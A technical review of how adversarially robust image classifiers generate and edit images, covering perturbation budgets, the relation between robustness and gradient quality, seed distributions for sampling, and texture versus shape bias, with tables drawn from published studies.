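A classifier can generate good images without being very robust. EGC (2023) is a classifier that learns the gradient of the image density by removing noise from images, as diffusion models do. It has an FID of 6.05 on ImageNet and an accuracy of 78.90%, but its robust accuracy is 13.56%, about a third of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's.

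Yin and colleagues also worked out what a network trained on their objective would learn under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and capacity and a loop that always finds the lowest energy. At the optimum, the network cannot distinguish generated images from real ones, so σ(−E(x)) = ½ and E(x) = 0 at every possible real image. E(x) is zero or higher everywhere else. Each class score on a real image then equals log p(y|x), which determines g there.

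Such a network models which images can occur, but it assigns the same density to a common photograph and a rare one, so it could not be used to estimate how probable an image is. In practice, the sampling loop stops long before it reaches a minimum, and the samples vary because they start from different photographs.

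## How the perturbation budget and the level of robustness change the image

A generated image depends on two perturbation budgets. The training budget affects what the classifier's gradients look like, and the generation budget limits how far those gradients can move the image from its seed. Papers tend to use ε for both, which makes them easy to confuse.

Generating an image needs a larger perturbation budget than training does. The generation budget has to be large enough to turn the seed into a different object, such as a fish, while the training budget has to be small enough that the original labels still fit the attacked images.

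### What a budget means for each colour value

The same ℓ2 budget allows very different changes in small and large images. Dividing it by the square root of the number of values, n, gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change per colour value:

$$\text{RMS change} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The square root is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the budgets that Santurkar and colleagues used convert as follows:

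| Images | ℓ2 budget | Use | RMS change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Training | 2.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | Generation | 138/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 3 | Training | 2/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 40 | Generation | 26/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 300 | Targeted attacks on photographs | 197/255 |

Santurkar and colleagues scaled the training budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with √n, where n is the number of values in an image, so the two budgets are almost the same per value. The generation budget is 60 times the training budget for CIFAR-10 but only 13 times for ImageNet, so CIFAR-10 images can change about five times as much per value as ImageNet images.

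The RMS figure is an average, and an ℓ2 budget allows some values to change more than others. The inpainting budget of 21 gives an RMS change of 14/255 over a whole photograph, but about 52/255 if the change is confined to the missing 60 × 60 patch. An ℓ∞ budget needs no conversion because it limits each value separately.

### When the number of steps is the real limit

A generation budget limits the image only if the image can reach it. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so no two 224 × 224 images are more than 388 apart in ℓ2 distance. From a photograph with values spread evenly over that range, the furthest possible image is about 296 away, so the budget of 300 rules out almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, two photographs whose values typically differ by 0.3 are about 17 apart, well inside the budget of 30.

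With budgets this large, the number and size of the steps can matter more. The longest possible move is the number of steps times the step size, which the image covers only if every step goes in the same direction:

| Task | Generation budget | Longest possible move |
|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution, Restricted ImageNet | 8 | 40 |
| Generation, ImageNet | 40 | 60 |
| Generation, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 30 |
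| Translation, two-class datasets | 60 | 40 |
| Targeted attacks, Restricted ImageNet | 300 | 500 |
| Maximising one feature, ImageNet | 1,000 | 200 |
| Matching a representation, ImageNet | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The last two rows are settings from Engstrom and colleagues. In the two-class translation task, the image can move a distance of at most 40, so raising the budget from 60 to 600 would have no effect.

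Images usually travel less far than the total length of their steps because the path bends. If all 60 steps of ImageNet generation, each of length 1, were at right angles, the image would end up only √60 ≈ 7.7 from its seed. To reach the limit of 40, the average cosine between pairs of steps has to be about 0.44, so the gradients must point in fairly consistent directions along the whole path. Two experiments with the same generation budget can therefore change the image by very different amounts if their step settings differ.

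### What appears as the image moves further

The editing tasks give a rough idea of what different perturbation budgets allow. A budget of 8, about 5/255 per value, is enough to sharpen an enlarged photograph. A budget of 40 can turn a blur into a recognisable animal. But the tasks also start from different images, so they do not isolate the effect of the budget.

Engstrom and colleagues' matching experiment isolates the effect of the generation budget, because they varied only how much the source photograph could change. The robust network's representation of the photograph came close to that of the target only when this budget was much larger than the training budget, but some of the target's main features already appeared at small budgets. Increasing the generation budget therefore makes the target's features appear gradually, so the budget can be used to control how much of the starting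 image to keep.

We can't tell from the experiment which budget a given class needs. Matching every number in a representation is a stricter goal than raising one class probability, so the generation loop may need a smaller budget.

The stopping point can also depend on a feature's value instead of the distance from the original image. Engstrom and colleagues added stripes or red limbs to a photograph by raising a single feature until its value exceeded that of every other feature in the representation. This kept the content of the original photograph. The rule adapts to each image, whereas a fixed budget allows the same distance whether the photograph already has faint stripes or none.

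### Three regimes of robustness

The training budget has a less obvious effect, because more robustness does not always give better gradients. Srinivas and colleagues measured this effect in the same CIFAR-10 networks they used to test off-manifold robustness. These networks ranged from barely to extremely robust.

They needed a number for how meaningful a gradient looks, so they compared it with the score from a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. If D(x, σ) is its estimate of the clean image behind x, for noise of standard deviation σ, then the score is

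$$\nabla_x \log p(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

The score is a vector that points from the image towards its denoised version, to which the model assigns a higher probability. Srinivas and colleagues displayed the score and the classifier's input gradient as pictures and compared them using LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which measures how much AlexNet's internal activations differ between the two. They plotted 1 − LPIPS, so higher values mean the pictures are more similar.

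They set the noise level σ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They chose these values because they gave the best-looking scores, and did so before making any comparisons with classifiers, so they did not tune σ to get the result they wanted.

On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose gradually with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell, whether the robustness came from gradient penalties, randomized smoothing or adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks for the small ImageNet images showed the same rise and fall. For full-size ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues used existing robust networks. The similarity only rose, presumably because none of those networks was robust enough to pass the peak.

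They divide the range into three regimes:

- **Weak robustness:** the network is accurate but still sensitive to changes off the data manifold, and its gradients look noisy.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** the network is still accurate and has become less sensitive off the manifold than along it. Its gradients look most like the score.
- **Excessive robustness:** the network also ignores changes along the manifold, including some that distinguish the classes. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients lose their resemblance to the score.

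"Bayes-aligned" refers to the theory that the best possible classifier has these properties. Nobody has such a classifier for photographs, so the networks in the experiment could not be compared with one directly.

### Why alignment falls again

The two-pixel example from earlier shows how too large a training budget destroys a good gradient. The images are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the ideal classifier ignores the second pixel, so its weights are (w₁, 0). The correct output is w₁, and an ℓ2 attack of size ε lowers it to w₁(1 − ε). If ε is below 1, a positive w₁ keeps the output correct, and the gradient points directly toward the other class.

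If ε is above 1, the attack can push each image past the midpoint between the classes. The attacked output is then wrong for every positive w₁, and a negative w₁ is even worse. The lowest loss is at w₁ = 0, where the classifier gives the same output for every image, so its gradient is zero.

Some photographs of different classes are closer together than others. As the training budget grows, it probably exceeds the distance between the closest pairs first, so the network would lose fine distinctions before coarse ones. This would explain why accuracy and alignment fall together gradually instead of disappearing at a single budget. Srinivas and colleagues suggest, as a guiding principle, that a network should be no more robust than the best possible classifier.

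Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, proved a more general relation. Take two correctly classified images, x_i and x_j, from different classes, and suppose that the network is linear around them, with a single boundary in between. The distances ρ from the images to the boundary then satisfy

$$\rho(x_i) + \rho(x_j) = \|x_j - x_i\|_2 \, \cos\theta$$

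where θ is the angle between the gradient and the line joining the images. For a given pair of images, greater robustness means a gradient that points more directly from one to the other. But the cosine cannot exceed 1, so the two distances cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. A training budget above half that distance is therefore impossible to satisfy for both.

Two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 illustrate this. The best boundary is the sphere halfway between them, at radius 1.15, which is 0.15 from each class. Every gradient there points along the radius.

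For real datasets, one study used GANs to estimate the smallest change that would turn an image into its nearest other class, then measured the cosine between that change and the network's gradient. Networks trained with PGD had a higher average cosine than standard ones, but the most robust network was not always the most aligned. This is compatible with alignment peaking at intermediate robustness, but it could also result from errors in the GANs' estimates or the networks' nonlinearity.

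### How far to trust the LPIPS measurements

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the score only approximates the gradient of an ideal classifier. In their theory, the ideal gradient has no background component, whereas following the score makes the whole image more probable, including the background. A classifier that is better at ignoring the background could therefore have gradients that are less similar to the score.

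The measurement also depends on g(x), the arbitrary function that can be added to every class score without changing any prediction. Srinivas and colleagues used gradients of the raw class scores, each of which includes ∇g, and on CIFAR-10 they added up all ten, so the total includes 10∇g. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores, where g cancels.

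LPIPS also agrees well with people's judgements of how similar two photographs look, but this agreement may not extend to gradients displayed as pictures, which adds further doubt. Nor does it directly measure suitability for generation, which needs useful gradients at every image along the path, not only at real photographs.

It is still fairly well supported that a peak exists, but its exact position is much less certain. The peak appeared with different training methods, and the CIFAR-10 result looked the same with a class-conditional diffusion model. The gradient images also look noisy at both extremes and meaningful in between.

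### How little robustness is enough

Some networks with very small training budgets already have recognisable gradients. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ attacks of four sizes and measured their accuracy under PGD:

| Training budget (ℓ∞) | Unmodified images | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
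|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients of all four adversarially trained networks followed the content of the images. Aggarwal and colleagues then ran an untargeted attack with a budget of 32/255. It only added noise to the images when run on the standard network, but on the others it often changed them into images of another class, turning a cat into a dog, a frog into a deer and a truck into a car. The network trained with a budget of 1/255 lost no accuracy on unmodified images but had almost no defence against an attack of 8/255. A network can therefore have aligned gradients without being robust by the usual standards.

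The gradients were compared by eye, so we cannot determine from that comparison whether they were as good at 1/255 as at 8/255. Two other tests measured numerically how useful the networks were, but not how their gradients looked. In one, networks trained on photographs of house numbers classified handwritten digits from MNIST. The standard network got 54.0% right, and the adversarially trained ones got 76.0%, 75.7%, 77.3% and 69.3% as the training budget rose from 1/255 to 8/255.

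The other test was to locate birds in photographs using networks trained only on class labels. The estimated box overlapped sufficiently with the true one for 60.4% of images with a standard network, and for 77.9%, 74.6% and 69.9% with networks trained at perturbation budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2. Among the robust networks, the one with the largest budget performed worst in both tests, which fits the idea that too much robustness discards useful information.

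Santurkar and colleagues remark that a CIFAR-10 network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 gave almost exactly the same results as one trained with 0.5, although the larger budget doubles the RMS change from 2.3/255 to 4.6/255. They give no measurements for this, and two budgets are too few to reveal a peak. But if the peak is broad, both budgets could easily be near the top.

Engstrom and colleagues' results also suggest that a wide range of robustness levels is usable. They trained one network on Restricted ImageNet and another on the full ImageNet, both with a budget of 3. Under an attack of size 3, the first classified 81.9% of images correctly and the second 35.2%, partly because Restricted ImageNet has nine classes, which are easier to tell apart than 1,000. Even so, they describe the visual results for the two networks as nearly identical.

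The best training budget probably also depends on the amount of data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on whole datasets, accuracy on unmodified images fell as the budget grew. With only a few training images, adversarial training could instead raise that accuracy, especially on MNIST.

### ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training

The norm determines which attacks the network has to resist. An ℓ2 budget of 3 allows an attack to turn three black pixels white. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 is too small for that, but on a 224 × 224 image it allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1.

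For a linear classifier with weights w, we can work out how the two kinds of training shape the gradient. The worst attack lowers the correct output by

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2 \;\;\text{for } \ell_2 \qquad\qquad \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;\;\text{for } \ell_\infty$$

Under ℓ∞ attacks, each nonzero weight increases the damage an attack can do in proportion to the weight's size, so a weight that contributes little to accuracy is best set to exactly zero. Under ℓ2 attacks, the damage depends on the length of the whole weight vector. A weight that is small compared with the others adds almost nothing to that length, so there is little reason to remove it. ℓ∞ training should therefore give sparser gradients than ℓ2 training. Consistent with this, the linear classifier that Tsipras and colleagues trained to tell 5s from 7s with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 ignored weakly informative pixels completely.

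The difference is less clear in deep networks. Tsipras and colleagues got edge-following gradients and recognisable images of other classes with both norms, but their budgets were not equally strong. On CIFAR-10, they trained the ℓ∞ networks against changes of up to 4/255 per value, while the ℓ2 budget of 0.314 allows an RMS change of only 1.4/255.

Santurkar and colleagues used ℓ2 training for all of their main results. They used ℓ∞ attacks to train the horse–zebra network that associated horses with blue sky, while ℓ2 training on the same photographs gave plausible translations. They attribute the association to the simplicity of the task, which a network can solve from the background, and do not claim that ℓ∞ training is worse in general.

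Yin and colleagues' results also favour ℓ2 training. Their ConvNeXt-L network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, could not improve the photographs it started from, while their ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 attacks, generated images fairly well. But the two networks also differ in size and design. Overall, ℓ2 training looks like the safer choice for generating images, but none of these comparisons changed only the norm.

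### Architecture and scale

Most of the networks so far are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and learns how they relate to one another. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) used gradients to push photographs towards chosen classes on several pre-trained networks. The transformer's changes had a grid-like pattern, which the paper suggests may come from the patches. The paper used a transformer without adversarial training, so the pattern might be weaker in a robust one.

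Robust training can also make transformers better at predicting how people judge image similarity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested how well networks predict which of two images people would find more similar to a third. Fine-tuning against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 improved the predictions of CLIP networks with several architectures, including transformers. These predictions depend on distances between representations, so they are only indirect evidence about gradients.

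Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared two convolutional networks with two transformers. All four had gone through adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last column gives their accuracy under AutoAttack with the same budget:

| Network | Type | Parameters | Unmodified images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
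| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

BigGAN generated 1,008 images on which two of these networks confidently disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network's answers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images where it was one of the two.

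Those figures are less bad than they sound, because the average over all four networks has to be 50%. On every image, the two networks give opposite answers, so each person agrees with exactly one of them. The comparison between networks is more informative, and none did clearly better than the others. Swin-L was right under attack about 20 percentage points more often than ResNet-101, but its decisions were no closer to people's.

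Seventeen other robust networks that played no part in making the images give a fairer measure of the overall level of agreement. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. When Reznik and colleagues also took confidence into account for the original four networks, they found a weak positive correspondence with people only for the two convolutional ones. The experiment searched BigGAN's inputs without using gradients, so it tests where the networks' class boundaries lie, not whether their gradients look meaningful.

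The variety of the training data may matter as much as the size of the network. Santurkar and colleagues argue that their method benefits from larger and harder datasets because a difficult task forces the classifier to learn more detailed features. For example, they turned horses into zebras and apples into oranges using a classifier trained on all of ImageNet, not just on those pairs. Because it had to separate 1,000 classes, it could not rely on a blue sky to recognise a horse.

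## How the starting image shapes the result

As Santurkar and colleagues point out, the generation loop is deterministic, so varied samples of a class require varied seeds.

The generation budget limits how much of the difference between two seeds can be removed. If the seeds are a distance D apart and each image can move at most ε_gen, the finished images are at least D − 2ε_gen apart. For example, two 224 × 224 photographs might start 116 apart. With a budget of 40, they must finish at least 36 apart, an RMS difference of about 24/255. On CIFAR-10, the equivalent starting distance is 17 and the budget is 30, so the loop could in principle turn both seeds into the same image.

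### A Gaussian for each class

Santurkar and colleagues draw each seed from a multivariate normal distribution that they fit to the training images of the target class:

$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

Here μ_y is the average image of the class. The covariance Σ_y records how much each value varies and which values tend to rise and fall together.

For 224 × 224 images, the distribution is fitted to training images shrunk by a factor of four in each direction, which leaves 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 values per image. Each seed is then enlarged by turning every pixel into a 4 × 4 block. At full size, the covariance matrix for one class would have 22.7 billion entries and take up about 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, compared with about 0.35 gigabytes after shrinking.

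An equivalent way to draw a seed makes it clearer what the seed can contain. If x₁ to x_n are the shrunken training images and z₁ to z_n are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then

$$x_0 = \mu_y + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,(x_i - \mu_y)$$

has exactly the required mean and covariance. Each seed is the average image plus a random blend of the ways in which all the training images differ from it. With 1,300 images, each difference typically gets a weight of about 2.8%, positive or negative, so no single photograph shows through. The blend keeps patterns that many images share, such as the usual colours and roughly where they occur.

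The formula also shows that seeds computed from n images can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. An ImageNet class has no more than 1,300 training images, so its seeds vary in at most 1,299 of the 9,408 possible directions. In Restricted ImageNet, "dog" combines 118 ImageNet classes and has enough images for its seeds to vary in every direction, while "crab" combines only four and does not. This limit probably does little harm, because the training images don't differ from one another in the missing directions.

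The lack of fine detail matters more. A seed contains nothing smaller than four pixels, so the classifier's gradient has to supply all finer detail, such as individual hairs and scales. The edges of the blocks may also leave traces in the generated image, as they did in super-resolution.

A single Gaussian also cannot represent several distinct poses. Suppose half the fish in the training set face left and half face right, and a feature has the value −1 for one direction and +1 for the other. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so 38% of seeds have a value between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no real fish. Santurkar and colleagues suggested using a mixture of several Gaussians per class to represent such groups, and generating seeds by a set procedure to give them a chosen structure or colour, but they tested neither idea.

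### Seeds of plain noise

Plain noise needs no training images, but the budget of 40 is too small for it. If every value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a 224 × 224 seed is about 112 away from a solid grey image, so the loop could not remove the noise within that budget, let alone form an animal. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding distance is 16, well within the budget of 30.

Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, compared noise with two other kinds of seed on CIFAR-10. One was the class Gaussian. The other was their own proposal, based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most:

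$$x_0 = \mu_y + \sum_i \lambda_i \alpha_i U_i, \qquad \alpha_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma)$$

The U_i are these directions, each singular value λ_i is larger the more the images vary along U_i, and σ controls the overall spread. Like a class Gaussian seed, a PCA seed is drawn from a Gaussian centred on the average image. It differs only in its spread and in leaving out the directions along which the images vary least.

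They used two classifiers trained by the same method, one against ℓ∞ attacks and the other against ℓ2 attacks, and scored 50,000 images for each combination:

| Training norm | Seed | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Random noise | 1.82 | 357.2 |
| ℓ∞ | Class Gaussian | 7.18 | 65.0 |
| ℓ∞ | Class PCA | 7.66 | 97.4 |
| ℓ2 | Class Gaussian | 8.75 | 27.7 |
| ℓ2 | Class PCA | 8.97 | 30.7 |

Noise failed almost completely. Its IS is close to the minimum of 1, and the displayed images have saturated colours and no recognisable shapes.

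The other two seeds are harder to rank than Mirza and colleagues suggest when they call PCA the better starting point. PCA has the higher IS with both classifiers, but the class Gaussian has the better FID. This may be because PCA seeds give clearer but more repetitive images, and only FID would penalise the repetition. The runs may also differ in more than the seed. The PCA figures are identical to those for their full method, which takes very small steps and adds momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of the previous ones. Changing the training norm affected FID more than switching between these two seeds.

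Starting from noise can work under other conditions. Engstrom and colleagues started from Gaussian noise and matched the representation of a chosen photograph, producing images that resembled it. They used an ℓ2-trained classifier and a very long run with effectively no distance limit. The target representation also specified much of the content, whereas a class label specifies almost none of it. Mirza and colleagues report their noise result only for the ℓ∞ classifier, so it does not show that noise fails with every robust network.

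### Photographs and sketches

A photograph of another class or a hand-drawn sketch already has a definite pose and composition, which a Gaussian blur lacks. The loop then mostly adds features of the target class to that layout. This gives the user direct control, because a sketch of an animal facing left should produce an animal facing left. The evidence that this works on sketches is a handful of displayed examples. For photographs, Santurkar and colleagues show randomly selected test images, which better guards against picking only the successes, but they do not count how often the change fails.

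Starting from photographs also makes FID harder to interpret, because a low final score is partly due to the photographs themselves. In Yin and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L test, the unmodified photographs had an FID of 44.46, which is better than the 65.0 for the finished images generated from class Gaussians in the table above, although the two tests used different datasets.

### The same feature from different seeds

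If a feature of a robust network represents a specific concept, raising it should have a similar effect on any seed image. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by maximising one feature at a time, each a single number in the network's representation, starting from randomly chosen photographs and from noise. With a robust network, maximising a given feature produced the same concept from every seed. With standard networks, the image often still resembled its seed or filled with abstract patterns.

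The researchers also checked that the concepts were not a by-product of the optimisation. For two randomly chosen features, they optimised a plain grey image and compared the result with the test photographs in which the feature was strongest. The same concept was visible in those photographs.

The seed can still affect where the concept appears and what surrounds it. In a ResNet-50, each number in the representation is an average over a 7 × 7 grid of positions in the image. Stripes on the left raise the average about as much as stripes on the right, so the objective hardly depends on position, and small differences within the seed can determine where the stripes appear.

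All of this evidence consists of images. Some grids show randomly selected features, which makes them more convincing, but Engstrom and colleagues did not measure how similar the images in a column are or what share of features behave this way.

### Noise at every step

The loop is no longer deterministic if it adds random noise at each step, as in Langevin sampling. Zhu and colleagues generate images this way, so the same starting image can lead to different results.

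The noise directly affects mainly fine detail. If it has a standard deviation of 0.01 per value and the loop takes 60 steps, each value would drift by about 0.077, or 20 grey levels, without any gradient. But the noise at neighbouring pixels is independent and mostly cancels over larger areas, so the average brightness of a 56 × 56 patch would drift by only about a third of a grey level. The noise can change the layout only indirectly, by pushing an early step towards a different arrangement that later gradients reinforce.

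In theory, if a Langevin sampler runs for long enough, its output no longer depends on the seed, and all the variety comes from the noise added at each step. The runs in these studies were evidently much too short for that. Mirza and colleagues also added noise at each step, but changing the seed from plain noise to a class Gaussian still reduced FID from 357.2 to 65.0. If the runs had been long enough, both seeds would have scored about the same.

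Neither group's samples show how much variety the added noise contributes, because the seeds were also random. Measuring this would require generating many images from a single seed and comparing them with images from many seeds.

### How varied the samples are

Santurkar and colleagues support their claim of diverse samples by showing several random images for each of a few classes. They don't measure how much the images within a class differ or report how often generation fails across seeds. Their FID score reflects both variety and realism, so it doesn't measure variety separately.

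Generated samples can still repeat the same features. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, examined CIFAR-10 images from their own earlier method and found that most of the cars were red and that the aeroplanes and birds had nearly identical backgrounds. They suspect that the PCA seeds cause this, because redness is probably one of the main ways photographs of cars differ. The seeds can only be part of the explanation, because the random weights α_i are as likely to be negative as positive, so a strong "red" direction should shift as many seeds away from red as towards it. The classifier's gradient probably pushes images towards red as well.

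They also varied the seed settings. Keeping fewer PCA directions made the images smoother and more alike, while a larger σ made them more varied but noisier. They call this a weak trade-off between quality and variety, and illustrate it with examples.

Their proposed solution fits a separate distribution for each seed:

1. Pick a random training image of the target class.
2. Find the images in that class most similar to it, using SSIM (structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions).
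3. Run PCA on this small group and draw the seed from it.

This is in effect a mixture of Gaussians with one component for every training image, a much finer version of what Santurkar and colleagues suggested in 2019. A group of similar fish is likely to face the same way, so its average can keep a definite pose.

Starting images from different groups have different energies, so a fixed number of steps might leave one image unfinished and push another too far. The 2025 method therefore stops updating each image when its joint energy reaches the average for real images of the target class. It also pushes the image away from the strongest competing class at each step.

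The similar images have to come from the target class. When Mirza and colleagues chose them from the whole dataset instead, the energies of other classes fell further than the target's, and unwanted features appeared. They illustrate this with energies from a single 50-step run, so it may not hold in general. Santurkar and colleagues did turn photographs of one class into images of another, but they used ten times as many steps.

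The displayed samples from the new method look more varied but lose some fine detail. Seeds fitted to a few similar photographs are much closer to the training data than a blend of the whole class is, so the loop might reproduce a training image with small changes. Zhu and colleagues checked for copying in their energy-based classifier, JEAT, by showing several generated images next to the ten most similar training images. None was a copy, but JEAT's images did not start from groups of similar photographs, so the check provides little evidence about whether such seeds lead to copying.

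## Texture, shape and global coherence in the generated images

A generated image can be easy to recognise but not make sense as a whole. When Kaur and colleagues used a smoothed network to generate an image of a solar dish, the result contained several overlapping dishes. They write that their images "often lack global coherence".

An image can have the right texture but the wrong shape, or the right shapes in an impossible arrangement. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as an elephant's skin. A picture filled with bottles also counts as a texture, though a single bottle does not. The paper defines shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. Neither term covers the global arrangement, which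 is how many objects there are, where they are and whether their parts join up.

### Why parts of an object multiply

The generation loop lowers a classification loss, so it adds whatever the classifier counts as evidence for the class. In a ResNet-50, each class score is a weighted sum of features averaged over a 7 × 7 grid of positions. Weighting first and averaging afterwards gives the same result, so the score is also

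$$S_y(x) = b_y + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} s_y^{(i)}(x)$$

where s_y^(i) is the evidence for class y at position i and b_y is a constant.

Suppose a solar dish covers 10 of the 49 positions, each with a local score of 20, and the other positions, b_y and the scores of the other 999 classes are all 0. The class score is then 4.1, and the probability of "solar dish" is 5.6%. A second dish covering another 10 positions doubles the score and raises the probability to 78%. The loss has no term that penalises the second dish.

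In a real network, each position responds to a large part of the image, so the network could learn to lower the class score when a second dish appears. But training does little to encourage this, because a photograph of ten dishes has the same label as a photograph of one.

Classifying ImageNet photographs hardly requires a view of the whole scene either. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each feature depends only on a small patch of the image. The correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 70.0% of images with patches of 9 × 9 pixels and 86.4% with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

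### Texture bias and shape bias

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on shape or texture by making 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made these with style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, and networks classified the same images. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

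Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran the test on adversarially trained networks after removing 80 images whose shape and texture cues agreed. The networks were trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3, the same limit Santurkar and colleagues used for their ImageNet generator.

| Shape bias | Standard (Geirhos and colleagues) | Standard (Chen and colleagues) | Robust (Chen and colleagues) |
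|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 26.4% | 65.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 25.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| People | 95.9% | – | – |

The two figures for standard AlexNet differ by 16 points, so the measure evidently depends on details of the set-up. The increase after adversarial training is much larger than that, except for AlexNet, where it is 22 points measured from the higher figure. The percentages also exclude images for which a network gave neither answer, which made up between 27% and 44% of the images in Chen and colleagues' tests.

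The texture bias comes largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The network's shape bias rose to 81%.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when one of the cues is missing. They used only photographs that both the standard and the robust version of a network had classified correctly, then altered them. Each cell gives the accuracy of the standard network, followed by that of the robust one:

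| Altered images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches shuffled | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
| Textures repainted | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Pure black and white | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |

Shuffling patches destroys shape but keeps most of the texture, and it hurt the robust networks' performance more than the standard networks'. The other changes remove texture, and the robust networks usually performed better on them. Chen and colleagues call this advantage consistent, but their figures show robust GoogLeNet doing slightly worse on repainted images.

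Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary photographs, which could distort such comparisons. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, controlled for this with an "underfit" network, which had ordinary training but reached only about the same accuracy as the robust one. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, these were the accuracies on images that each network had classified correctly before the change:

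| Altered images | Standard | Underfit | Robust (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters shuffled | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| 4 × 4 patches shuffled | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |
| Pixel values pushed almost to 0 or 1 | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |

The underfit network was closer to the standard network than to the robust one on two of the three tests, and fell between them on the third, the 4 × 4 shuffle. Lower accuracy therefore explains only part of the difference.

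The same results show why a shape bias does not guarantee a coherent picture. The robust network still recognised 58.1% of the photographs after their quarters were shuffled, so the contours it relied on often fit within a quarter of the image. The loop follows the class score, so it corrects a jumbled object only to the extent that the jumbling lowers that score. But in the examples Chen and colleagues show, shuffling sharply reduced the robust network's confidence, so its gradient probably favours a sensible arrangement somewhat.

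The robust networks' internal features are simpler than the phrase "shape bias" suggests. Chen and colleagues labelled each feature with the human concept whose location in images best matched where the feature responded. Robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard version, but 20% fewer detectors for whole objects and 26% fewer for object parts. Switching off robust AlexNet's texture detectors one at a time disrupted its shape-based answers about as much as its texture-based ones. Evidently, a network can use stripes and edges to recognise shapes.

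### Coarse and fine detail in the gradient

Any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad light and dark areas, and high frequencies carry changes over a few pixels. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the classifiers' errors. A standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies, but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones.

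They also ran PGD on both networks. The standard network's perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies, while the robust network's were concentrated in low frequencies, much like natural images.

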